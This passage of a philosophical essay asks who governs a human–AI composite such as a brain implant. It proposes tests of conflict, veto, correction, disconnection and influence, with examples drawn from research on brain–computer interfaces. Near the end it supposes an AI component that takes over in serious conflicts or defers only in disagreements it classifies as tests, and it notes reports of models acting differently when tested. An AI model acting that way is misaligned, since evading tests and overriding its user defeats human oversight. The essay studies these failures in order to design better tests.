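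That would weaken the first premise, but it might not make the question of who governs any easier. In another comment, David Mathers pointed out that realism combines two separate ideas. One is that something physical in the system represents its goal, and the other is that there is a precise fact about what this thing represents. A frog snaps at flies and at other small black dots. The pattern of firing neurons that makes it snap is real, but it may be unsettled whether that pattern represents flies or black dots. Likewise, a signal in a composite might represent "keep her savings safe" without settling whether "safe" means what she means by it or what the AI component's training rewarded.

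### What the complete list contains

Belrose and Pope also give a reason to accept the third premise, that choosing between ascriptions adds nothing once we know everything a system would do. They argue that a system's goal cannot change unless its behaviour also changes in some possible situation. They say that anyone who denies this must believe that a goal can change without making any practical difference.

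The word "possible" matters because two composites could behave identically for fifty years and still have different goals, if there was some situation, perhaps one that never arose, in which they would have acted differently. So the list in the third premise has to cover every situation the composite could ever face, and nobody has such a list for a real composite.

Belrose and Pope acknowledge that reductionism leaves a major question open. The data used to train an AI system may illustrate many conflicting patterns of behaviour, and they say it is not known which of these will have more influence in situations unlike the training data. They still think reductionism is useful because it turns vague questions about goals into questions about behaviour that researchers can study. But elsewhere in the post they describe the task of training much more narrowly, as producing systems that behave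 well in all the situations they are *likely to encounter*.

Parfit makes the same point about death. When we ask whether we are about to die, he says, we ask because we don't know what will happen to our bodies, and seldom because we wonder how to use a word. The question becomes one about language only after we have learned the other facts. People who ask who governs a composite are usually in the same position, since they know only some of the facts and want to learn the rest.

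A deflationist can accept this and argue for asking about the rest of the list directly, since "who governs?" is a clumsy way to ask about it. Whether dropping that question would lose anything depends on how rival goal ascriptions are related to each other. Two philosophers who agreed about most of this subject disagreed about that relation.

### Two thermometers, or two gamblers

Donald Davidson accepted that different interpretations of a person could fit equally well, and this did not trouble him. He compared them to temperature scales, in a passage that Dennett (1991) quotes in *Real Patterns*. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, but the different numbers do not contradict each other, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. Davidson thought that, similarly, several sets of sentences may each capture everything significant about what someone thinks.

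If rival goal ascriptions are like temperature scales, the deflationary conclusion follows easily. Some rule would convert one ascription into the other, so anyone who knew one could work out the other without a complete list of what the composite would do. The rescaled preferences in the earlier table were like this, and arguing about which row was correct would be like arguing about whether it is really 32°F or 0°C outside.

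Dennett thinks the analogy is flawed and starts instead with pictures made of dots. A program prints five black bars on a grid of 900 dots and adds some random errors. We could send someone an exact copy by listing all 900 dots, or by saying "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then listing the exceptions. If the second description is shorter, Dennett says, the pattern is really there. If we don't care about the exceptions, we can just say that the picture shows bars with 25% noise. Somebody else might find some order in the noise and give a longer description that leaves fewer errors. We can both make money betting on the next dot if we each allow for our own error rate.

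Suppose Brown and Jones are both interpreting Ella. They attribute mostly the same beliefs and desires to her, and both predict her behaviour well over the long run. But each simplifies her a little differently, so their predictions sometimes differ. Brown is right in some of these cases and Jones in others, and neither can find a pattern in the results that would help him improve.

Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argues that even if she does, it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better. Jones can put his failure down to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Someone who examined Ella closely in her last moments would have found evidence for Brown's prediction, but only by ceasing to treat her as a rational agent and looking at how her brain works. Both men had agreed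 to ignore that detail in return for quick predictions. So there can be two real patterns in what one person does that support opposite predictions about whether she will live, and no deeper fact makes either of them the true account of what she believed and wanted.

Dennett was writing about a single person. To extend his example to a composite, suppose Ana and Ben have each predicted 1,000 decisions about the woman's savings. Ana assumed that the woman's goals govern, and Ben assumed that the AI component's do. They made the same prediction in 900 cases and were right in 880 of them. In the other 100 they made opposite predictions, and each was right 50 times, with no discernible pattern in who was right. Overall, each was right 93% of the time.

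Then the woman's father falls seriously ill. Ana expects the pair to sell the investments and pay for his care, while Ben expects it to keep the investments. No rule converts Ana's ascription into Ben's, and it matters a great deal to the father which prediction is right.

The third premise is still true, because a complete list would tell us what the pair would do if her father fell ill, but nothing less would. It doesn't matter which of two temperature scales you use, however little you know. But if you have to predict the pair's next decision from Ana's ascription or from Ben's, your choice affects what you expect and how you prepare. Even if there is no fact about which of them is right about the pair's goals, we may still know little about what the pair will do.

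The deflationist has a good reply. Ana and Ben are really disagreeing about whether the pair would sell the investments, and that question has an answer, so they should try to find it instead of asking who governs. This is obviously the right advice if they can test the pair in a realistic simulation of the father's illness. But they can't simulate everything. To predict what the pair will do in an untested situation, they have to generalise from the tested ones, and "she governs" and "it governs" are two ways of generalising. Dennett accepts that we could make better predictions by working everything out from the physical details, but says that this would usually take an unbearable amount of calculation. So the deflationist can replace some uses of the question with tests, but she will need to ascribe goals for the rest, and Dennett's example suggests that the facts may not determine which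 goals to ascribe.

Dennett imagined Ella, though, and did not describe a real person whom two interpretations fit equally well. He concedes that in many cases one interpretation would eventually do better, and claims only that this need not happen in all of them. In composites with a simple coupling rule, one interpretation probably would do better. Suppose a third engineer looked at the 100 disagreements and noticed that Ana was right whenever the woman's brain signal was clear, and Ben whenever it was noisy. Her description would be better than both of theirs. She would be describing when each component gets its way, as the deflationist recommended, without naming anyone as the governor. Dennett's kind of indeterminacy seems more likely where the two components have spent years adapting to each other and no short description of the rule exists.

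### An ordinary person's goals

The deflationary argument might prove too much, because its premises seem just as good when applied to a person instead of a composite. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any goal fits a person's behaviour if we allow odd enough assumptions about how she pursues it. By the same argument, the question of what she wants would be empty even when she plainly wants something, such as a cup of tea.

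One reply is that the second premise is false of ordinary people, because the normative assumptions people share rule out nearly all rival ascriptions of goals to them. Parfit similarly says that in nearly all actual cases, questions about whether someone is the same person have answers. With a composite, we share such assumptions about only the human component, and we have hardly any about how the two components should combine. On this reply, people and composites differ only in degree, since a self-deceived person's goals may be indeterminate too.

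But this only shows that questions about an ordinary person's goals have answers. The questions could still be empty, like the question of whether the trees on the hill are a copse. If we knew everything the woman would do in every situation, then on the deflationist's premises we would learn nothing more from hearing that she wants a cup of tea.

This doesn't imply that she wants nothing. Parfit thinks we are right to say that there were never any witches, only persecuted women, but he doesn't think we should say the same of nations, even though a nation exists only because people live together in certain ways on some territory. Goals could be real in the way nations are. Mathers, in his comment on Belrose and Pope's post, complained that some philosophers go further and deny that our thoughts are about anything. Taken literally, he said, this would mean that nobody has ever thought about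 going to the shops for milk. A deflationist doesn't have to believe that. As Mathers noted, someone who thinks that mental states are real, but consist in how people are disposed to behave, can agree that people sometimes want a beer.

The argument may still apply too widely. A course on Parfit at NYU had students consider whether most philosophical questions would be empty by his definition. If every question about anyone's goals is empty once all the other facts are known, then "whose goals govern?" is no worse than "what would she like for her birthday?", which we will keep asking. Emptiness alone is therefore not a reason to stop asking who governs a composite. The deflationist also needs to claim that the question has no answer for some composites, which depends on how many really are indeterminate and how many only seem so because nobody has studied them for long enough.

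### Responsibility and consent

In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett mentions two people who agree about everything a machine will ever do, but disagree about which of its outputs are errors because they have different ideas of what program it is running. He says there is no answer to which program it really is. We could say the same of the woman and her AI component. If Ana thinks the pair serves the woman's caution, she will call its risky purchases mistakes. If Ben thinks it serves the AI component's taste for growth, he will call it a mistake whenever the pair holds back. They agree about what the pair does, but if each were hired to repair it, they would make opposite changes. Even without the word "error", they can still disagree about which behaviour somebody *ought* to change.

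Many people would say this is why we cannot give up the question of whose goals govern. Suppose the pair sells the house the woman inherited from her mother, and her brother, who owned half of it, sues her. The judge has to decide whether she sold it. He can hardly hold a pattern in behaviour responsible, so it seems he needs to know whose decision it was.

Chalmers's treatment of free will seems to support this objection. He says that if two philosophers arguing about whether we have free will stop using the phrase and still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible for their actions, their dispute was not merely verbal. Similarly, Ana and Ben could agree about everything the pair would do and still disagree about whether the woman is to blame for the sale.

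The deflationist can answer that the remaining disagreement is about blame, which Ana and Ben can discuss without first deciding who governs. Parfit argues that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those others can matter morally. His example is a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. We can correctly call the patient alive, but if the heartbeat does not matter in itself, it cannot start to matter because it entitles us to use the word "alive". To think otherwise would be to treat language as more important than reality. By this argument, the judge should ask whether the woman knew about the sale, whether she could have stopped it, and whether the implant had altered her mood that morning. If "she governed" just summarizes facts like these, it cannot give him any further reason to hold her responsible.

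Another philosopher, Mark Johnston, argues the reverse, that the higher-level fact can be what matters and that the lower-level facts then matter because they make it up. On his view, we might care whether the woman could have stopped the sale because that bears on whether the sale was hers. He also objects that Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters if everything consists in the movements of particles and no particle matters in itself. Parfit replies that his argument covers only cases where someone who knew the lower-level facts and understood the words could work out the higher-level fact. He says nobody could work out the facts about a person in this way from the movements of particles.

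Parfit's approach seems better for the sale of the house. If a judge knew everything about what the woman understood, intended and could have prevented, it is hard to imagine him changing his verdict on being told who governed the pair. But the approach still relies on goals, because saying what the woman intended ascribes a goal to her, though not to the pair. The deflationist has to assume that we can ascribe goals to her even when we can't ascribe them to the pair.

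This assumption is most likely to fail for consent. Suppose the AI component can stimulate the woman's brain, and the manufacturer offers an update that would give the AI component more influence. She would have refused it in January, but by June, after months of stimulation, she says yes. The judge can know all of this and still not know whether her "yes" should count. He won't find out by asking whose goals governed the pair in June, because he would first have to decide which goals were hers, as with the night shifts. So the objection is right that consent requires some answer to "whose?", but facts about goals won't provide it.

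The judge still has to decide, and the decision matters. Parfit notes that the law sometimes has to answer empty questions, for example by ruling that an audio system is still the same one if the new parts cost less than half its original price. He calls such answers "mere decisions", which may suggest that any answer would do. Chalmers is more helpful here because he treats what a word ought to mean as a substantial question, especially for words that carry praise, blame or legal force. If courts ruled that a woman consents to everything she fails to cancel, manufacturers could profit by making it tiring to cancel. If they instead counted only what she would have chosen without the implant, someone who had lived with one since childhood might never be able to consent to anything.

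Parfit's club could have avoided its problem by making a rule about revival while it was still meeting. Before her operation, the woman could likewise write down which of the pair's decisions should count as hers and whether a later change of mind should override those instructions. Her instructions might prove unwise, but the judge would have an answer she gave before anything stimulated her brain.

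## Tests of who prevails: conflict, veto, correction and disconnection

If people are to stop asking who governs a composite, they need something better to ask. The deflationist offers them conditionals. Each one describes a situation and says what the composite would do in it, so engineers can try it out, or at least disagree about a definite outcome. Research on power and on human control of machines suggests five:

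1. *Conflict*: if the human prefers one action and the AI component prefers another, the composite does what the human prefers.
2. *Veto*: if the human tries to stop an action that the composite has started, it stops before the action takes effect.
3. *Correction*: if the human tells the composite to give up an aim, it no longer acts on that aim, even in situations she did not mention.
4. *Disconnection*: if the human tries to end the coupling, it ends.
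5. *Influence*: if the AI component does something that could change what the human wants, she goes on wanting what she would have wanted anyway.

A yes to any of these is evidence that the human governs. Swapping the human and the AI gives five more tests, such as whether the AI can stop an action the human started, as a car's automatic emergency brake can overrule the driver. The answers can also vary by situation. The human may win every conflict about lunch but lose every one about money, or be able to stop a purchase at noon but not while asleep.

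A veto works only if it arrives before the action is complete. Suppose the pair plays a tone and transfers some money two seconds later. The woman takes half a second to notice the tone and a second to decide, and the software takes 0.2 seconds to read her decision, so she can stop the transfer with 0.3 seconds to spare. If the transfer went through after one second, her cancel command would still function but would arrive too late. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* raises this problem for systems that act much faster than people can. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, supervisors also often have an incomplete picture of what they are approving, and they tend to accept whatever an automated system proposes.

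A veto stops one action, while a correction changes later ones. A woman who has cancelled fifty risky purchases started by the AI component has a working veto, but if the component then starts a fifty-first, she has not corrected it.

Disconnection can be partial, or it can mean losing an important ability. Richter (2026) points out in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* that a patient may be able to turn off an implant, but surgeons cannot easily reverse the operation that put it there. Someone who speaks through her implant would lose her voice if she ended the coupling.

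The influence test is needed because the other tests take the human's preferences as given. Richter discusses a good person who has been brainwashed into doing bad things. She does them intentionally, because of beliefs and desires she now has. If an AI component had done the brainwashing, she and the AI would do exactly what she preferred, and she would seem to be in charge. Nobody can directly observe what she would have wanted without its influence, but engineers could compare her choices in weeks when the implant stimulates her brain and weeks when it doesn't.

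### Power as a difference between two probabilities

Political scientists have long asked similar questions about people. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B "to do something that B would not otherwise do". Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who sends drivers left at a junction where most would otherwise go straight on does have power over them.

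Dahl measures the amount of power by comparing two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99%, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading, using this threat, is 0.98. This measure, M, can also be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the son goes swimming because of the request.

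Dahl restricted his definition of power to relations between people, so applying it to an AI component extends it. Suppose the woman and her AI component abandon 5% of planned purchases when she has no objection and 85% when she objects. Her power to stop purchases by objecting is the difference between these rates, 0.80. This number does not depend on how strongly she or the AI component feels, so we don't have to choose units for their preferences.

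The two components' shares of power also do not have to add up to 1. Suppose a purchase goes through only if the AI component recommends it and the woman agrees. Whenever one has said yes, the other's answer decides the matter, so each has an M of 1. Under the earlier weighting formula, we would have had to divide a fixed amount of influence between them.

But M does not measure who has more power overall. Dahl can get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town. The New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thinks there is no answer to whether he or the police department has more power, because no single scale combines the kind of response, the number of people who respond and the change in probability. The deflationist can say the same about whether a woman who controls her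 appointments has more power than an AI component that controls her messages.

Dahl also requires A to act before B responds. In his example, a company's top officials obey every policy its president announces, but the head of the sales department turns out to have suggested each one to him first. Similarly, a woman might give all the instructions in a composite, each just after the AI component had suggested it to her. The pair would do everything she told it to, and only a record of who proposed what would show where the instructions came from.

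### Responding to someone's reasons

A person can have great power over a machine without being properly in charge of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) mainly discuss weapons that choose their own targets. They mention an operator whose whole job is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. If the weapon cannot fire without him, his M is 1. They do not think he controls it in the sense that matters, because he lacks the information and the options to do anything else.

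Meaningful control has two proposed conditions. The *tracking condition* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The *tracing condition* requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one human who helped to design or operate the system. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains tracking as a kind of covariation, in which the system's behaviour should change when the controller's reasons or goals change. On this account, covariation matters more than the causal link from her controls to the machine.

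Dahl's measure depends on how the pair's behavior changes with what the woman does, while tracking depends on how it changes with what she has reason to want, even if she does nothing. Suppose her father falls ill, and the pair sells some investments to pay for his care before she has thought of it. If she would have wanted this, the pair has tracked her reasons, though she exercised no power. A pair that obeyed all her commands could still fail to track her reasons if she gave those commands without understanding their effects.

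Tracking comes closer than M to what people hope for from a merged agent, but it is harder to test. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to software that advises on clinical decisions, notes that applying the tracking condition means establishing whose moral reasons are relevant, and which ones. The correction test requires only that the woman say what should change and that engineers check whether it does.

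### A weight on commands

Some real couplings have an explicit number for how much each side contributes. In *shared control*, a robot or cursor follows a mixture of the user's commands and a computer's. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common formula:

final command = (1 − α) × human's command + α × AI's command

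The human has full control if α is 0, and the AI system does if α is 1. Suppose a woman steers a cursor left at 10 centimetres per second, the AI component steers it right at 5, and α is 0.4. The cursor moves left at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or 4 centimetres per second.

The two commands share a unit, like the voltages in the earlier example, so we can compare them directly. But α is a weight on commands, and we may learn very little from it about the weight of anyone's goals.

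A high α can serve the human's goals. In many of these systems, the AI component infers which target the user wants and then steers towards it. If it infers correctly and α is 0.9, the cursor goes where she wants, although her own signal hardly affects its path. Farhadi and colleagues say that designers typically let α rise as the system becomes more confident about what the user intends.

Even when α is low, the AI component can determine where the cursor ends up. Suppose the woman's brain signal is so noisy that each step is equally likely to push the cursor one unit left or right. The AI component always pushes one unit right, and α is 0.2. Over 100 steps, the AI component moves the cursor 20 units to the right. The woman's pushes mostly cancel out, typically leaving about 8 units in one direction or the other. The cursor almost always finishes on the right, even though her commands had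 four times the weight.

Blending does not require the system to represent a goal. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a method for training robots in which a human demonstrator can step in while the robot is moving. The method uses the same formula to mix only the human's and robot's movements, without any list of goals the demonstrator might have. It then trains the robot on the blended movement, so stepping in also affects what the robot does later. This is a partial form of correction, because with α at 0.5, half of the movement the robot learns from was its own.

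Averaging can also produce an action that neither side wanted. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that the average of two safe paths may be unsafe. If a woman steers left around a tree and the AI component steers equally far to the right, an α of 0.5 steers them into the tree. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) calls such failures catastrophic and hard to predict. That paper is promoting a rival method, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the failure in the tree example. A test of who prevails therefore has to allow for the possibility that neither side does.

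*Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) blends probabilities instead of movements. If the human always goes left, the AI component always goes right, and the human's weight is 0.7, the pair goes left seven times in ten. The weight can vary by situation, and the paper recommends a low one wherever the user "cannot be trusted to make the right decisions". Whoever makes that judgement has power over both components. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) says that computing the blending weight α is usually the hard part, because it depends on the task, the uncertainty of the robot's policy, and the user's skill, intentions and preferences. So we may need to know what the user wants before we can set α or learn anything from it.

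Losing a conflict over commands may be good for the user. Designers of brain-controlled wheelchairs and similar devices have mostly used shared control for functions such as emergency stops and obstacle avoidance, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*. Someone who drifts towards a wall presumably doesn't want to hit it. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes other interfaces that let the user choose a goal and leave the movements to the machine. She would then prevail in conflicts about where to go, but not about how to get there. However, *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that users have preferred more control even where a more autonomous system could do the task better.

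### A robotic arm with an AI copilot

Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested a coupling of this kind in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the study had four participants, one of them paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Software decoded the movements the participants were trying to make, and an AI "copilot" helped complete them.

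In one task, the participants had 24 seconds to move a cursor to each of eight targets arranged in a circle, and had to hold it there for half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to four marked positions on a table. Team member Sangjoon Lee told Hart (2025), in *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, that the copilot inferred what the user intended from the surroundings (such as video of the arm), the dynamics of the task, the history of the user's control and the decoder's current output.

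With the copilot, the participant with paralysis hit cursor targets at 3.9 times his previous rate, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the others improved 2.1 times. The participant with paralysis moved the four blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not do it alone. In an easier version with one block and one target, he succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The other three together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it.

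These gains are large, but Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved in the study, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that it had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks did not simulate daily life. He also said that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". Whether that is true depends on which test of control we use.

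The experiment avoids one difficulty with the conflict test. The researchers did not have to work out what anyone wanted, because they told the participants which block to move where. A conflict could also arise without the copilot having a preference for any block, because it could help with the wrong one.

The user steered the arm until it came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available block or target. The arm then picked up or put down a block automatically, whether or not he wanted that block. The paralysed participant did seven runs with four blocks. In four of those runs, Lee and colleagues used a stricter rule that also took into account the direction in which he was steering. In one of these four, the arm picked up the wrong block. Twice it reached a target but failed to put the block down. The researchers left these errors in the results because they only made his performance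 look worse.

The study's supplement describes no way to call off a pick after it has begun, and the arm waits five seconds after each one before it can start another, so it is unclear whether the user could veto a pick. A user who got the wrong block could put it down and fetch the right one, or move a block that was on the wrong target. This repaired the result without changing the rule, so the arm might make the same mistake again. The researchers, rather than the user, could correct the rule, and they changed it between runs.

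Disconnection is simple because the cap comes off without surgery. The cap only reads brain activity, so the copilot cannot change anyone's preferences by stimulating the brain. The copilot might still change them over months of use, as people come to attempt whatever the arm does well, but five sessions of moving blocks would be unlikely to show that.

Fernández is therefore right that the user keeps control under the disconnection test. Under the conflict test, he is right about most of the table but wrong about the last 2.54 centimetres. The copilot takes over there, which is partly why it helps.

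### Feeling in control

Sometimes the easiest way to find out whether someone controls a device seems to be asking her. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) did this with patients from the first human trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Fifteen people in Australia received the device, and six volunteered for interviews. Five spoke in person, for about an hour each on average, and one answered by email.

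Electrodes on the brain's surface recorded its activity, and an algorithm tailored to each patient estimated when a seizure was likely. A hand-held unit then showed a warning. The patient could take medication, go somewhere safe, or do nothing. The implant never acted on its own, so by design all six patients kept the final say over what they did.

Their experiences differed widely. Four felt more confident and more in control, including a man who could now do activities such as playing cricket. One of the four, Patient 6, found the device alien at first but came to feel that "it was me, it became me". Gilbert and colleagues call this embodiment. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and "just kept on doing my own thing". Patient 3 had largely pretended that her epilepsy didn't exist, and now had a device that was "always beeping and always red". She felt she had no control over what she would do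 and became depressed. The researchers call her experience estrangement.

Felt control and actual control can differ. Patients 3 and 6 had the same kind of device and the same freedom to ignore it, but Patient 3 felt powerless while Patient 6 felt that nothing could stop her. Patient 3 may not have been mistaken, since constant warnings may have left her with less say over her days even though she was free to disregard each one. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that first-person reports do not provide enough context to judge whether they are objectively accurate, and that findings from so few patients do not generalise.

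The warnings changed what Patient 6 did far more than what Patient 4 did. If we extend Dahl's measure to devices, the implant had more power over Patient 6, who felt most in control, than over Patient 4, who ignored it. But a weather forecast also gets people to do something they would not otherwise do, such as carry an umbrella, and nobody thinks it governs them. Dahl's measure does not distinguish between telling someone what she wants to know and making her act against her will. The conflict test does, which is a reason to use both.

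Interfaces that act on the user's behalf allow for other mistakes about control. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, distinguishes between experiencing an action as yours and its actually being yours. With many interfaces, the user imagines the movement she intends, and the device decodes what she imagined. But she may imagine several movements at once. A chess player choosing between two moves might see the cursor make the one she was about to reject. Mehta argues that, on some theories, such a movement is voluntary but not intentional.

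The opposite mistake is probably more common with a good copilot. Farhadi and colleagues say that when the machine infers the user's intentions accurately, its help feels like an extension of her own will. That feeling shows only that the two usually agree, so she could feel completely in control of the composite even if she would lose every conflict with the machine.

### A profile of one invented composite

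Ines is an invented lawyer with an invented implant. It reads her intended speech and can stimulate her brain to relieve fatigue. Its AI component answers her messages and books her appointments, and its makers trained it to keep her clients happy. Some engineers put the pair through the five tests, with these equally invented results:

| Test | Situation | Outcome | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict over appointments | She wants to decline a meeting and the AI component wants to accept, 100 times | The pair declines 90 times | Ines |
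| Conflict over messages | She wants a blunt reply and the AI component wants a soothing one, 100 times | The pair sends the soothing one 85 times | AI component |
| Veto over messages | She tries to stop a message that leaves half a second after a tone, 100 times | She stops 3 | AI component |
| Correction | She tells the pair to stop taking weekend work | It takes none for the next three months, even from new clients | Ines |
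| Disconnection | She gives the command to switch off | The coupling ends within a second, though the electrodes stay in; the AI component has no such command | Ines |
| Influence | The engineers compare 20 evenings with stimulation and 20 without | She wants to work on 15 evenings with it and 5 without it | AI component |

Three rows favour each side, but the tie means nothing, because if the engineers had split the appointments into two rows, Ines would have led four to three. As with the professor and the police, we have no common scale for deciding how many soothing messages are worth one cancelled meeting.

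The engineers can use the profile without combining its results into one score. If they held each message for three seconds, Ines would have time to stop it, and the veto row would probably change. A longer delay wouldn't help with her evenings. For that, they would have to examine the stimulation and whether the AI component turns it on when a client is waiting.

Different people would need different rows. If a client complained that a soothing message had promised him too much, a court would want to know that Ines preferred a blunter reply and had half a second to stop the one he received. The court would care much less that she could have switched the whole system off. If she agreed one evening to stronger stimulation, her doctor should look first at the influence row, and ask her again after a few weeks without the stimulation.

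## Cases in which the tests mislead

A profile like Ines's could be accurate in every row and still mislead someone who wanted to know whether she runs her own life. Philosophers have long collected examples in which what a thing would do differs from what it is doing or what it is like. These examples mostly concern people, wires and poisons, so applying them to composites is an extension. The deflationist has a reply to each, usually adding more conditionals to the list.

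### A device that never acts

Most philosophers once accepted that a person is morally responsible for what he did only if he could have done something else. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, rejected this principle with an example. Black wants Jones to do something, but will interfere only if he has to. If he saw that Jones was about to decide otherwise, he would force the decision he wanted with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct tampering with Jones's nerves. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him for that reason, because everything happened just as it would have without Black.

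In Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982), a neurosurgeon named Black secretly inserts a computer-controlled mechanism, much like an AI component, into Jones's brain while removing a tumour. If Jones inclines towards voting for Carter, the computer makes him decide to vote for Reagan, and he does. If Jones decides on Reagan by himself, the computer only keeps monitoring him, and this is what happens.

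If we treat Jones and the computer as a composite, the computer governs it by the conflict test, because the pair would vote for Reagan whichever candidate Jones preferred. By Dahl's measure of power, neither of them had any power over the vote, although Jones plainly cast it for reasons of his own. Jones's power is the probability that he votes for Reagan if he inclines towards Reagan, minus the probability if he inclines towards Carter, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The computer's power is the probability that he votes for Reagan with the device in his head, minus the probability without it. This is also 1 − 1 = 0, because he would have voted for Reagan anyway. If there had been a 30% chance of his preferring Carter, the computer's power would have been 0.3 and his would still have been 0.

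In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) distinguishes two kinds of control. He imagines steering his car to the right when he could have steered it to the left. He has *guidance control* because he actually guides the car, and *regulative control* because he had the power to guide it differently. If a hidden fault would have taken the car to the right even if he had turned the wheel to the left, he lacks regulative control but still guides the car. Jones likewise has guidance control of his vote, but he fails the conflict and veto tests because they detect only regulative control.

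The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains a test for guidance control that Fischer and Mark Ravizza later proposed. The test asks whether the *mechanism*, meaning whatever in the person actually produced the action, would have responded to different reasons if nobody had been waiting to interfere. In the encyclopedia's example, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo while a benevolent demon stands ready to make him play if he shows any sign of stopping. If Jimi Hendrix had walked in and asked for some guitar, the demon would have kept Zappa at the banjo, but without the demon Zappa would have picked up the guitar. His playing was therefore responsive to reasons, even though the demon was present.

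This suits the deflationist. She can add a row to the profile recording whether Jones would have voted for Carter if he had preferred him and the device had been absent, along with the device's log, which shows that it never acted. Anyone deciding whether to blame Jones for his vote needs the log and the row that assumes the device is absent. If Jones learned of the device and wondered whether to have it removed before the next election, he would need the row that assumes it is present.

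Some philosophers deny that Jones lacked an alternative. The device has to detect some early sign, such as a moment of hesitation, and *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the reply that Jones could have given that sign. Peter van Inwagen argued that a vote the computer caused would have been a different event from the one Jones cast, so Jones could have avoided the one he cast. Fischer answers that the mere possibility of something different is not enough. Jones would need an alternative in which he acted on his own reasoning, which he would not have done if the computer had stepped in.

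That seems right about blame, but the early sign matters a great deal to an engineer. A man who hesitates before a hundred votes and is overruled each time has the same voting record as a man who never hesitates, so an engineer can tell them apart only by reading the log.

The veto test can also mislead when the person does nothing and lets a plan go ahead, as will often happen in a composite. Fischer describes John, who sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to swim out, not knowing that sharks would have eaten him on the way. Fischer thinks John may be to blame for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. He contrasts this with Alison McIntyre's example of a forest ranger who decides not to light a backfire that would have stopped a fire. The ranger doesn't know that fanatical environmentalists have hired a neurologist, who would have changed his mind if he had seriously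 considered lighting one. McIntyre thinks the ranger is responsible for failing to stop the fire, because he would have succeeded if he had decided to light the backfire and tried to.

Suppose two women each let a reckless purchase through. The first woman's cancel command is broken, though she doesn't know it. The second woman's command works, but her implant would have steered her away from thinking of using it. Neither could have stopped the purchase, yet only the first woman fails the veto test, because the test covers only what happens if she tries to cancel. If engineers sent a hundred cancel signals through the second woman's device, all hundred would succeed. To find the fault, they would have to ask whether she would try to cancel a purchase when she had good reason to.

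### Deference that disappears when someone needs it

A natural way to explain sugar's solubility is to say that sugar would dissolve if someone put it in water. The five tests explain a composite's deference to the human in the same way. *Minkish dispositions* quotes a well-known problem for such explanations, devised by the philosopher C. B. Martin. A dead wire is connected to a machine called an electro-fink, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would conduct if you touched it, but it is dead until you do. A machine that worked the other way round would make a live wire go dead whenever anyone touched it.

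A composite's deference could vanish in a serious conflict. Suppose a woman's AI component gives way to her in every small disagreement, but also monitors her stress and takes over when she seems too upset to decide well. A serious conflict would upset her, so the AI would stop deferring just when she needed it to. Engineers could run a thousand trials on minor matters, such as lunch and pocket money, without discovering this.

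*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) describes a rule of this kind in a reported feature of the Tempest, a fighter jet now in development. Sensors in the pilot's helmet would monitor brain signals, and the AI could take over if the pilot lost consciousness or seemed overwhelmed by stress. This is sensible when the pilot has passed out, but a pilot who is frantically trying to stop the AI might also look overwhelmed.

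An AI component could also defer to the human only in disagreements it classified as tests, just as Martin's original wire became live only when touched. The engineers' tests would then produce the deference they recorded. Researchers reported in 2025 that AI models can behave differently when they detect a test.

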